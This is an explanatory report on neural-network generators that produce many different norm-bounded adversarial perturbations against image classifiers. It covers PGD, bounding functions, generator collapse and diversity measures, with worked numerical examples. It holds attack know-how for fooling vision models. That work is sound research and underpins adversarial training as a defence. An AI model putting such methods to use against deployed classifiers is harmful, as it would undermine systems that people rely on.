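# Random generators of diverse adversarial examples within a norm bound

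## What is a random generator of adversarial examples, and why ask it for more than one?

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that accurate neural networks will mislabel a picture after a change to its pixels that a person can hardly see. They called the altered picture an adversarial example. The change, called the perturbation and written δ, turns an image x into x + δ. A random generator of adversarial examples is a second neural network that outputs such a perturbation. It takes in random numbers, often together with the image under attack, and each new draw should yield a different perturbation that makes the classifier err.

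An attacker needs only one perturbation to get one picture mislabelled. People who build random generators give several reasons for wanting many. Two perturbations can look quite different and still exploit the same fault in the classifier, which is a difficulty for all of these reasons.

### Small, and worst-case

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs altered by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Unlike random noise, these perturbations are chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, and the classifier still classified 51% of the barely legible images correctly. Perturbations computed for the classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

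The definition has changed little since. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies adversarial examples under evasion attacks, in which the attacker modifies the inputs to a finished model, and describes them as similar to the original sample under some distance measure. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also describes them in terms of a very small distance between the original and adversarial inputs.

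That distance is usually a norm of δ, and three norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker fixes a limit ε, the norm bound, and the perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε make up the norm ball. For an image of two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ1 ball a diamond. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change a little, while an ℓ1 limit lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest stay the same.

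Most work on random generators uses ℓ∞. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) sets ε to 0.3 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The ball roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use it as such an approximation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and call fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later research.

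With the ball fixed, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, y the true label, and L a loss that grows as the classifier puts less probability on y. Szegedy and colleagues had instead chosen a wrong label and looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that produces it. They were looking for the single closest adversarial image, though they allowed that there may be ties. With a norm ball, more than one perturbation can succeed, because any δ inside the ball that makes the classifier err counts.

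### Projected gradient descent

The cheapest way to attack the problem is a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and returns to the ball after each one:

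δᵗ⁺¹ = Π( δᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x + δᵗ), y) ) )

The step size is α. The projection Π replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. The starting perturbation δ⁰ is usually a random point in the ball.

For example, an attacker might perturb a two-pixel image x = (0.50, 0.20) with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.10 and a step size of α = 0.04. After some steps, the perturbation is δ = (0.08, −0.03) and the gradient at x + δ is (2.5, −0.7). The step uses only the signs of the gradient, so it is (+0.04, −0.04), and the new perturbation is (0.12, −0.07). The first entry exceeds the limit, so the attacker projects the perturbation back into the ℓ∞ ball by clipping each entry separately. This gives (0.10, −0.07) and the attacked image (0.60, 0.13). With an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, projection would shorten the whole vector from a length of 0.139 to 0.10, giving about (0.086, −0.050).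 In practice, the attacker also keeps every pixel within its valid range.

The adversarial example that PGD finds depends on its starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points all reached nearly the same loss but lay far apart. The angles between them were close to 90 degrees, and the distances were about what one would expect between two random points in the norm ball. So a single image can have a great many adversarial examples that are equally good by the attacker's own measure. This is the best early evidence that a random generator has many different examples to find. It also shows that a large distance between two perturbations establishes little, since the ordinary attack produced such distances without any special effort.

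### Training a network to do the attacking

PGD starts from nothing for every image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, proposed paying the cost once, by training a network g whose output is the adversarial example itself. They freeze the classifier f and adjust only the weights of g, so as to minimise, over many training images,

β · L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x))

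The term L_X is the squared difference between the new image and the old one. The term L_Y is small when the classifier ranks an attacker-chosen label first and keeps its other labels in their original order. A larger β penalizes changes to the image more heavily. After training, an attack takes one forward pass through g and no further access to f.

One version of the network redraws the whole image, and another only adds a perturbation to it. On MNIST, one architecture of the redrawing version made the classifier give the chosen label to 69.1% of digits at β = 0.010 and 95.9% at β = 0.001, but the digits looked less like the originals at the lower β. Against a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, twenty networks, spread over several architectures and four target labels, had success rates from 0% to 92.1%.

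Each of Baluja and Fischer's networks is deterministic and gives one output per image, so getting a second attack on the same image with the same target label meant training a second network. They claimed "exceptional diversity of output" for the method, but supported this with a gallery of randomly picked successful adversarial images and no measure of diversity. The images do differ strikingly, but they come from several networks with different architectures and target labels. One network darkened the lines on a runway until they faintly resembled a zebra's stripes, and another speckled a dog's face with orange dots that were classified as a volcano. The perturbation-adding networks mostly ignored the input, and each put nearly the same pattern in the same place on every photograph, though the pattern varied from network to network.

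A stochastic generator is meant to remove that need. It takes a vector of random numbers, the latent code z, as an extra input, so that δ = g(x, z), and drawing a new z takes almost no computation. *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modelling* (2019) describes the result as a distribution over adversarial examples for a given input, from which an attacker can draw a diverse set. The objective above doesn't force the output to depend on z, so the generator can collapse, meaning that its output barely changes with z.

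### Which attacks count

Some generators don't take the image as input and compute δ = g(z). Their perturbations have to work on whatever image the attacker adds them to. A perturbation that fools a classifier on most images is called universal. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) built a generator of universal perturbations in *NAG* (Network for Adversary Generation). An image-specific generator has an easier task on any single image, because it can tailor the perturbation to that image.

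Researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may at most be able to query it. Attackers who can't send queries usually build the attack on a surrogate model they control and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target model. Papers on generators call this black-box too, but the term understates what the attacker knows, because the surrogate and target have often been trained on the same dataset, and NIST lists access to data distributed like the training data among its assumptions for an intermediate "gray-box" category.

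Two scores recur. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies, so it also counts images that the target misclassifies even without the perturbation.

The definition excludes any attack without a norm limit. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023), for example, uses a generative network to alter an image's internal features so that it needs no limit on pixel changes. Variety is easy to achieve without such a limit, since the attacker may change the image as much as realism allows. Strictly speaking, the definition also excludes Adversarial Transformation Networks, because their penalty discourages large changes without capping them, but this report includes them as precursors.

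The other exclusion is random noise that does not make the classifier err. Noise can satisfy any norm bound, and no two draws are alike, so a set of noise patterns would score very well on most measures of distance between perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues tested noise on a small digit classifier with two hidden layers. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused errors on 0% of the digits, while computed perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 caused errors on all of them. Diversity therefore matters only among perturbations that each make the classifier err.

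### Adversarial training

The main defence uses the attack as a source of training data. Szegedy and colleagues already mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training set of a digit classifier, and its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with the best standard regularisation they cite. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a min-max problem, with θ for the classifier's weights:

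minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the attacked image. In practice, each round runs PGD on every image in the batch, then updates the weights on the results, using the true labels. The measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under every attack tried. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. These figures are upper limits, because an untried attack might lower them.

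The formula has no term that rewards variety, and one perturbation that attains the maximum is enough. If PGD always found such a perturbation, generating many perturbations would add nothing to training. The case for diversity in adversarial training therefore depends on the inner problem being so hard that any single attack solves it badly or in a predictable way.

### Three reasons for wanting many attacks

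Mopuri and colleagues want many perturbations in order to map the classifier's weaknesses. They observed that existing methods for finding universal perturbations produce nearly the same one each time, even with a different starting point or data order. Such a method shows that a universal perturbation exists but reveals little else about the set it came from. Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, make a similar claim for a stochastic generator of image-specific attacks, whose perturbations they say "comprehensively reveal the vulnerability of the target classifier". This is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a classifier's weaknesses to compare with a generator's output, and Mopuri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no samples from the distribution they are trying to model. They also cite evidence that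 adversarial perturbations fill large connected regions. If that is right, a thousand draws from one region might all reflect the same weakness.

A second hope is that more diverse examples will improve adversarial training. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* that a classifier trained against one attack may overfit to that attack, and that one algorithm may be unable to explore all the possible perturbations in so large a space. For instance, classifiers trained on FGSM examples have often failed against attacks with several steps. But Mądry and colleagues conjecture that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies on gradients alone, in which case more variety at the same strength should add little. Settling the question would require measuring robust accuracy under attacks absent from training and separating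 the effect of variety from that of strength. Jang and colleagues report more robust classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they describe their perturbations as both stronger and more diverse than those of earlier generators, so their main result alone doesn't show which property caused the improvement.

The remaining reason is transfer to other models. Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022) argue in *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that gradient attacks move greedily in one direction, settle in a poor local optimum and overfit to the surrogate, whereas a generator that explores many perturbations should find some that fool other models too. "Poor" here has to mean poor on the target model, since Mądry and colleagues found that different optima have almost the same loss on the surrogate itself, at least for small images. The claim to test is therefore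 that exploring widely on one model finds perturbations that also fool a different one.

Another remedy for overfitting to the surrogate is to train against more surrogates. Baluja and Fischer's networks, when trained against one digit classifier, succeeded on 82.5% of images against that classifier but on only 15.7% against another with the same architecture and different initial weights. Training against three classifiers at once, the original target and two with other architectures, raised the success rate against that other classifier to 34.7%, even though it was not one of the three. Each network still gave only one output per image.

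## How does random input become a perturbation within the bound, and why can it have no effect?

A generator works in one forward pass, without PGD's projection after each step, so the network itself has to enforce the bound. Its last layer outputs one unrestricted number per pixel value, the raw output u, and a fixed function turns u into a perturbation δ inside the ball. In training, the gradient of the loss has to pass back through this function to reach the generator's weights. Some of these functions block much of the gradient, and they can also erase differences that the latent code produced in u. More fundamentally, a generator may ignore its code because the usual loss doesn't reward using it.

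### Functions that enforce the bound

Several generators with an ℓ∞ limit use the scaled hyperbolic tangent:

δ = ε · tanh(u)

The function ε tanh(u) is applied to each entry separately, and since tanh stays between −1 and 1, every entry of δ lies strictly between −ε and ε. Mopuri and colleagues use it with ε = 10 on pixel values from 0 to 255. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, adopt it because it makes explicit projection unnecessary. Its slope is ε(1 − tanh²u), which is ε at u = 0 but only about 0.01ε at u = 3. The gradient passed back through an entry at u = 3 to the rest of the network is therefore multiplied by about a hundredth of the factor applied at u = 0.

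Clipping is simpler:

δ = min(max(u, −ε), ε)

Clipping leaves entries inside the limit unchanged and moves all others exactly onto it, so its slope is 1 inside the limit and 0 outside. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the problem this causes for an attacker who optimises a single image and must keep its pixels between 0 and 1. If the clip is inside the loss function, a pixel can drift far past the limit and get stuck there, because the gradient is zero and doesn't push it back. Clipping the pixels themselves after every step avoids this but can interfere with optimisers that use momentum. Using a tanh as a smooth version of the clip also avoids getting stuck. A generator can't clip after each optimisation step instead, because its clip is part of the function that training differentiates.

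In practice the three methods differed modestly, and the choice of loss mattered more. With the loss that Carlini and Wagner found most effective, all three methods succeeded on every digit tested. The average ℓ2 distortions in their average case were 3.47 for tanh, 4.11 for the clip inside the loss and 3.41 for clipping after each step. These results come from attacks on individual images. Flat spots might affect a generator less, since its weights are shared across many images and a pixel with zero gradient on one image may have a nonzero gradient on another.

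Rescaling shrinks the whole pattern at once. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, use

δ = u · min(1, ε/‖u‖)

with either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. A raw output already inside the ball stays where it is, and any other lands on the surface. Under ℓ2 this is the same as PGD's projection. Under ℓ∞, where PGD clips, rescaling divides every entry by the largest one, so a single extreme pixel weakens the whole perturbation. Once u is outside the ball, making it longer changes nothing, and the gradient in that direction is zero. Gradients in other directions survive but shrink as u grows.

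Other versions rescale the output to a fixed budget. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, begin training with perturbations at a tenth of the permitted size and raise the scale whenever the training loss stops improving. In *OMG-ATTACK* (2023), Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano divide the raw output by its average absolute value and multiply the result by a budget, so every perturbation has the same ℓ1 norm and the network can't produce a weaker one. They also tried an ℓ∞ limit, but training did not converge, and the discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish attacked images from real ones, always succeeded.

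The table shows these functions applied to the two-pixel raw output u = (3, −0.5) with ε = 1. Each slope is the change in an entry of δ per unit change in the same entry of u.

| Function | δ | Slope, first entry | Slope, second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled tanh | (0.995, −0.462) | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Clipping | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Rescaling, ℓ∞ | (1, −0.167) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Rescaling, ℓ2 | (0.986, −0.164) | 0.009 | 0.32 |
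| Fixed budget, ℓ1 | (0.857, −0.143) | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The flat regions matter for randomness because ℓ∞ attacks tend to change pixels by the maximum allowed amount. FGSM does this by design, and Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their trained ℓ∞ generator also used the maximum magnitude at each pixel. Suppose that different latent codes move a pixel's raw output between 2.5 and 3.5. With ε = 10, tanh turns this range into 9.87 to 9.98, and the difference disappears when the perturbation is rounded to whole pixel values. To change the pixel noticeably, the code would have to move the raw output most of the way to zero or beyond, but the gradient that could train the network to do this is tiny. A diversity loss has the same problem because its gradient passes through the same slope.

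### The clip to valid pixels

A separate clip keeps the attacked image x + δ within the valid range, usually 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. This can't break the norm bound, because the clean pixel is already valid and the clip only moves the attacked pixel back towards it. But it makes the effective perturbation depend on the image. If a pixel has the value 0.98 and δ adds 0.03, the pixel rises by only 0.02, and the gradient through the clip is zero for that pixel.

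The effect is strongest on handwritten digits, because most of an MNIST image is pure black background, where clipping to the valid pixel range cancels any negative entry of δ. Two perturbations that differ only in such entries may be far apart yet produce the same attacked image. It is therefore safer to compare perturbations after clipping than before.

### Where the random numbers enter

The simplest design gives the generator only a latent code, δ = g(z). Mopuri and colleagues draw ten numbers uniformly between −1 and 1, then pass them through a dense layer and a stack of upsampling layers to produce an image-sized output. Hayes and Danezis start from 100 normally distributed numbers. Poursaeed and colleagues start from a random pattern the size of the image. They write that changing the pattern can yield diverse perturbations, but they train with one fixed pattern, so training doesn't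 establish what the network does with any other.

Dong and colleagues' image-specific generator, δ = g(x, z), takes the image x and a uniform random code z as input. Bar Tal and colleagues add the noise deeper in the network, as extra channels beside the image features. Training can set the weights on these channels to zero, and the noise then has no effect. This is easy to overlook because the perturbations still vary from image to image. To test whether z matters, one has to hold x fixed and redraw z.

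In Huang and Zhang's generator, an encoder computes the latent code z from the image instead of drawing it at random, so the same image always gives the same perturbation. The attack uses randomness only later, when the attacker searches for a better z against a target model that they can query but not inspect. The attacker draws Gaussian samples around the current z, queries the target with the perturbation from each, and uses the losses to estimate which way to move z.

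A different design has the network predict a distribution. For each pixel value it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and Dong and colleagues then compute

δ = ε · tanh(μ + σr)

where r is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for each pixel value. Writing the noise this way lets the gradient reach both μ and σ. They also have a slower version that optimises μ and σ separately for every image. The randomness can disappear here in two ways. The network can make σ very small, or it can make μ so large that tanh flattens the noise. With σ = 0.5, one standard deviation of noise moves a pixel by 0.46ε when μ = 0, but by less than 0.01ε when μ = 3. The noise is also independent from pixel to pixel, so this distribution can't represent a choice between two whole patterns. It could make each pixel uncertain, but most draws would then mix pieces of both. The independence is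 a simplification made for speed, and the method would also accept richer distributions.

A generator can also run several times, adding a little to the perturbation at each step:

δᵗ⁺¹ = Π( δᵗ + g(x, δᵗ, zᵗ) )

If each zᵗ is a fresh draw, an early difference changes the input to every later step and may grow, or it may shrink if all the paths lead to the same maximum of the loss. Recursion alone adds no randomness. For example, the recursive image generator in *One Pass Is Not Enough* (Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, 2026) takes in the same noise at every cycle, so the repeated passes refine one draw.

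### What ten numbers can reach

A perturbation δ for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. If a generator computes δ from a code z of ten random numbers, its possible outputs form a surface of at most ten dimensions. The matrix of derivatives ∂δ/∂z has 150,528 rows but only ten columns, so its rank is at most ten. A small change in z can therefore move δ in at most ten independent directions, and applying tanh or clipping does not add any.

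The same limit applies to generators of whole images. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats it as a weakness of standard generative attacks, whose adversarial images must lie exactly on the generator's surface. Its attack instead adds the difference between two points on the surface to the original image. With k latent numbers per point, this allows 2k dimensions, still far fewer than the number of pixels.

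A generator with a short code therefore misses almost every perturbation in the norm ball. Its outputs can still vary widely, because the surface they lie on can bend. Even a single curve could pass close to any hundred perturbations, however different. An image-specific generator also has a different surface for each image.

Mopuri and colleagues also tried codes of 50 and 100 numbers. The fooling rates were very close to those with ten, and the perturbations looked less varied. They judged the variety by eye, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the length of the code did not limit their generator.

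A short code can even help an attacker who has to search. Huang and Zhang applied the same search method to pixels and to latent codes. Against one digit classifier, the search over pixels succeeded on 97.88% of images with an average of 4,380 queries, and the search over codes succeeded on 98.00% with 1,064. Low dimension doesn't fully explain the difference. AutoZOOM, an earlier method that compresses the search with a network trained only to reconstruct images, needed 5,874 queries against that classifier, more than the search over pixels, though it needed fewer against two others. The codes seem to help because the surface they map to contains perturbations that fool classifiers.

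This limit matters much less for designs that use more random numbers. A design with ten recursive steps and ten new random numbers per step can vary its perturbations in up to 100 dimensions. The design that predicts a mean and spread uses one random number for every pixel value, so its perturbations can differ in every direction, but they can still all be one pattern with added noise.

### Why collapse is the expected result

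Suppose a generator has ample capacity, a long code and no flat regions. If its only goal is to raise the classifier's loss, it still has no reason to produce more than one perturbation. Dong and colleagues show this with a single inequality. For any distribution of perturbations inside the norm ball,

average loss over the distribution ≤ loss at the best single perturbation

This holds because an average can't exceed the largest value averaged. A generator that always outputs a best perturbation reaches the right-hand side, and no varied generator can do better.

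For example, suppose the loss has two maxima, A with a loss of 1.0 and B with a loss of 0.9. A generator outputs A with probability p and B otherwise. Its average loss is

p · 1.0 + (1 − p) · 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1p

An even split gives an average of 0.95, and always choosing A gives 1.0. The average rises linearly with p, the probability of choosing A, so gradient-based training tends to increase p until it reaches 1. B then drops out, even if it is a good attack that exploits a different weakness. For the even split to score higher than always choosing A, a diversity loss would have to give it a bonus of more than 0.05.

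Variation around a single maximum also lowers the average loss. Near A, the loss might fall off as 1 − c·d², where d is the distance from the peak along some direction and c measures how sharp the peak is. If the generator adds noise of standard deviation σ in that direction, its average loss is 1 − cσ², which is highest at σ = 0.

The argument depends on a gap between the maxima, but the PGD end points that Mądry and colleagues compared had nearly equal losses. If A and B both had a loss of 1.0, the average would be 1.0 for every p. Producing both attacks would then score the same as producing one, so the loss still wouldn't reward variety.

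Even when A and B have equally high loss, the generator's continuity can favor producing only one of them. A neural network is a continuous function, so as the code moves gradually from a value that gives A to one that gives B, the output must pass through intermediate perturbations. Suppose the loss is 1 at A and B but 0.2 in between, and a tenth of all codes land in between. The average loss is then 0.92, while a generator that outputs only A gets 1. This disadvantage would nearly vanish if a path with high loss connected A and B, which is plausible given the evidence for large connected regions that Mopuri and colleagues cite.

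Hayes and Danezis tested a generator without any diversity loss. Once a perturbation makes the classifier err, their loss depends only on the perturbation's size. On CIFAR-10, they trained one generator on a single fixed code and another on codes that changed throughout training. Against one classifier the error rates were 66.1% and 66.6%, so random codes made almost no difference to the attack's success.

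Hayes and Danezis's generator did not collapse completely. On ImageNet, the mean squared difference between the outputs for two codes kept increasing during training, and a standard index of structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, never rose above 0.8. They conclude that the outputs are distinct but have high structural similarity. They also raise the perturbation scale during training, so some of the growth in squared difference may reflect larger perturbations. These results are consistent with a loss that neither rewards nor penalizes variety, so that any variety arising from the random initial weights and the course of training can persist.

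Collapse is also a familiar problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator that learns to tell its images from real ones. It is a failure of training in a GAN, because the ideal generator would reproduce the whole range of real images. A generator that repeats one image should also stop fooling the discriminator once the discriminator learns to recognise that image. Mopuri and colleagues replaced the discriminator with the classifier under attack and froze its weights. Collapse is then an optimal solution, because a perturbation that works keeps working however often the generator repeats it. Adversarial training does update the classifier, which can make an earlier best perturbation obsolete, but the best response at any given moment is still a single perturbation.

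### Remedies

Every remedy for a generator whose random code has no effect has to add a reward for varied outputs, which the classifier's loss lacks. Mopuri and colleagues add a loss that pushes apart the classifier's internal responses to different perturbations. A ratio loss rewards a large distance between two outputs relative to the distance between their codes. Dong and colleagues reward entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Where they can't compute it, they reward outputs from which a second network can recover the code. Bar Tal and colleagues reverse a contrastive loss, which normally trains a network to represent two versions of an image alike, so their loss rewards the generator when the classifier represents two attacked versions of the same image differently.

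GAN research offers more options, which *Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) sorts into new losses, changes of architecture such as using several generators, discriminators that examine several samples together, and steadier training procedures. Using several generators would be easy to apply to perturbations, although they could all learn the same attack. Steadier training would probably help little, because the objective would cause the problem with perturbations even if training worked perfectly.

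Rewarding overall spread may also solve only part of the problem. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) points out that many different codes can give indistinguishable outputs even when the outputs are diverse overall. A generator of perturbations might output one pattern when the first number in the code is positive and a very different one when it is negative. The average distance between its outputs would be large, but it would produce only two attacks. The paper argues for constraints that act directly on the mapping from codes to outputs.

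Image generators can also collapse to similar images, and two other proposals from 2026 address this. *JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes a trained image generator and shifts its random starting point in the directions that change the final image most. It finds these directions from the matrix of derivatives of a predicted final image with respect to the starting point. On one group of prompts, the average pixel distance between images for the same prompt rose from about 324 to 458, while an image quality score fell from 0.668 to 0.602. The paper calls these shifts perturbations, but they act on the generator's sampling process and are not meant to fool a classifier.

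Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues combine their recursive design with a training method that matches every real image to its nearest generated image and pulls the two together, so that no real image is left without a generated neighbour. In a separate test with ordinary GAN training on photographs of animal faces, the recursive design alone raised recall from 0.507 to 0.565. Recall is the share of the real data that the generator covers.

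No published work appears to have tried either proposal on adversarial perturbations. The matching method would need a collection of real examples, which Mopuri and colleagues did not have, though the end points of many PGD runs might substitute for them. *JIVE* would be easier to adapt, since a generator with ten random numbers has only ten columns of slopes. But if the generator has fully collapsed, all those slopes are close to zero and no change to the code will help. If it has collapsed only partly, larger changes might produce variety that ordinary draws miss, and the attacker would then have to check that the new perturbations still fool the classifier.

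## How can one tell whether two perturbations are genuinely different?

Two perturbations can differ in their pixel values, in how the classifier responds to them, or in the fault they exploit. For someone who wants to map a classifier's weaknesses or remove them through training, two perturbations count as separate attacks only if they exploit different faults. Nobody can observe faults directly, so papers report a diversity measure, a number computed from a finished set of perturbations. All the measures below can give a high score to a set that contains only one attack, and some can also give a low score to a set that contains several.

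### Distance and angle

The most direct measure is the average ℓ2 distance over all pairs in a set of n perturbations:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ ‖δᵢ − δⱼ‖₂, summed over pairs with i < j

Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only direction:

cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) = δᵢ · δⱼ / (‖δᵢ‖₂ ‖δⱼ‖₂)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two perturbations that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. If both perturbations have the same length r, their squared Euclidean distance is 2r² times their cosine distance, so either distance can be calculated from the other.

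Neither number means much without a baseline. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, and ε = 8/255 is about 0.031. For two perturbations drawn uniformly at random from the ℓ∞ ball, the difference in each entry has a variance of 2ε²/3. Summing over all entries gives a squared distance of about 2.02, or a distance of 1.42. ℓ∞ attacks tend to produce perturbations at the corners of the ball, where every entry is ε or −ε. Two random corners agree in about half of their entries and differ by 2ε in the rest, which gives a distance of √(1,536 · 4ε²), or 2.46. Opposite corners differ by 2ε in every entry.

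| Pair of perturbations | Length of each | ℓ2 distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uniform draws from the ball | 1.00 | 1.42 | about 90° |
| Two random corners | 1.74 | 2.46 | about 90° |
| Two opposite corners | 1.74 | 3.48 | 180° |

These figures assume that no pixel is close enough to black or white for clipping to shorten the perturbation. They vary little from pair to pair, and about 99% of the distances between random corners lie between 2.40 and 2.52. The first two rows also show that a generator can raise its average distance from 1.42 to 2.46 by using more of its budget to make longer perturbations, without changing the angles between them.

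Dong and colleagues reported an average distance of 1.95 between learned perturbations, compared with 1.56 between those from PGD with random restarts. If their limit was 8/255, the usual one for such images, the perturbations in each set are further apart on average than samples of uniform noise, but closer together than random corners of the allowed region.

The near-right angles that Mądry and colleagues measured between PGD's end points are weak evidence that the perturbations are genuinely different. In 3,072 dimensions, two unrelated vectors are usually within two degrees of perpendicular, so the result rules out little beyond near-copies. They also followed the loss along the straight line between two end points. It fell by a constant factor towards the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of that dip may occur simply because the midpoint of two orthogonal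 perturbations of equal length is only 71% as long as either one. End points that are far apart could therefore still lie in a single broad region of successful attacks.

Two groups reached opposite conclusions about the perturbations that one method produces. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for the same classifier by shuffling the training images. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.1, which they took as proof of diversity, although they noted that the five "exhibit a similar pattern". Mopuri and colleagues judged perturbations that the same method produced for the same classifier architecture to be nearly alike.

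A fair baseline for a cosine similarity of 0.1 between universal perturbations would be the similarity between random patterns of the same smoothness. Two unrelated noise patterns of 224 × 224 × 3 entries typically have a similarity of only about 0.003 in size, but universal perturbations are smoother than noise and have far fewer independent parts than pixels. Smooth patterns with only 100 independent parts would often reach 0.1 by chance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't give this baseline, though it might have settled whether their perturbations are genuinely different.

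### Inflating the distance

A generator can score well on distance with one attack and some harmless noise. Suppose an attack needs only a fifth of the 3,072 entries to make the classifier err. The generator fixes those 614 entries at the same values every time and fills the other 2,458 with random signs. Any two of its outputs then have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 and a distance of

2.46 · √(1 − 0.2) = 2.20

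This distance is well above the 1.42 for uniform noise and above the 1.95 that Dong and colleagues measured. If the generator fixes a share s of the entries, two perturbations have a cosine similarity of s and are 2.46√(1 − s) apart.

The noise would rarely spoil the attack. If the loss is roughly linear and equally sensitive to every entry, the 614 fixed entries all raise the loss, by 614 units in total. The random entries mostly cancel and typically change it by about 50 units in either direction. This is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' tests on digits, where Gaussian noise larger than the computed perturbations caused no errors.

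Nothing shows that Dong and colleagues' perturbations are of this kind. But the average distance of 1.95 can't rule it out, because their distribution has independent noise for each pixel value around a learned mean.

Shifting a pattern sideways has a similar effect. If a perturbation consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between ε and −ε, shifting it by one pixel turns it into its opposite, at the maximum distance of 3.48. Yet a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and may respond to both in much the same way. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how well perturbations survive such shifts, aiming each one at a chosen label on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The success rate of image-specific perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% once they were shifted by more than eight pixels,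 while that of universal perturbations stayed clearly above chance. Shifting is therefore an easy way to create apparent variety mainly for universal perturbations, and it may partly explain how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' five perturbations could look alike and still be almost orthogonal.

### Differences inside the classifier

Comparing the classifier's responses instead of the pixels removes much of this problem. If φ(x) stands for the activations of some layer, the distance between two perturbations on image x is

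‖φ(x + δ₁) − φ(x + δ₂)‖

Noise that the classifier ignores should add little to a distance measured between the classifier's activations or output probabilities for two perturbed images. Mopuri and colleagues use such a distance as their diversity loss. They tried Euclidean distance on two convolutional layers and cosine distance on the output probabilities, and chose the latter because it produced the most varied-looking perturbations. They evaluate the trained generator by other means, which is sensible because a generator will probably score well on the quantity it was trained to increase.

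The distance between a classifier's responses to two perturbations can be large simply because one of them failed to fool it. Suppose a classifier has the labels cat, dog and car, and the image shows a cat. One perturbation leaves the output at (1, 0, 0), and another changes it to (0, 1, 0). Their cosine distance is 1, the largest possible for probabilities. Two successful attacks with outputs (0, 1, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 1) for car also have a distance of 1. A generator that fails on half of its codes could therefore score the same as one that always succeeds and produces two different labels. Measuring the distance only between perturbations that both fool the classifier would fix this.

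Two almost identical perturbations may produce very different outputs if they fall on either side of a boundary between two wrong labels. An attacker can also produce different outputs on purpose. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes one method that aims at different wrong classes in turn and another that picks starting points by pushing the outputs in random directions. This variety helps an attacker who needs only one success, but it doesn't show that each output comes from a separate fault.

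### Counting the predicted labels

Mopuri and colleagues add their perturbations to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and count the fewest labels needed to cover 95% of the predictions. A low count means that the perturbations push most images towards a few labels.

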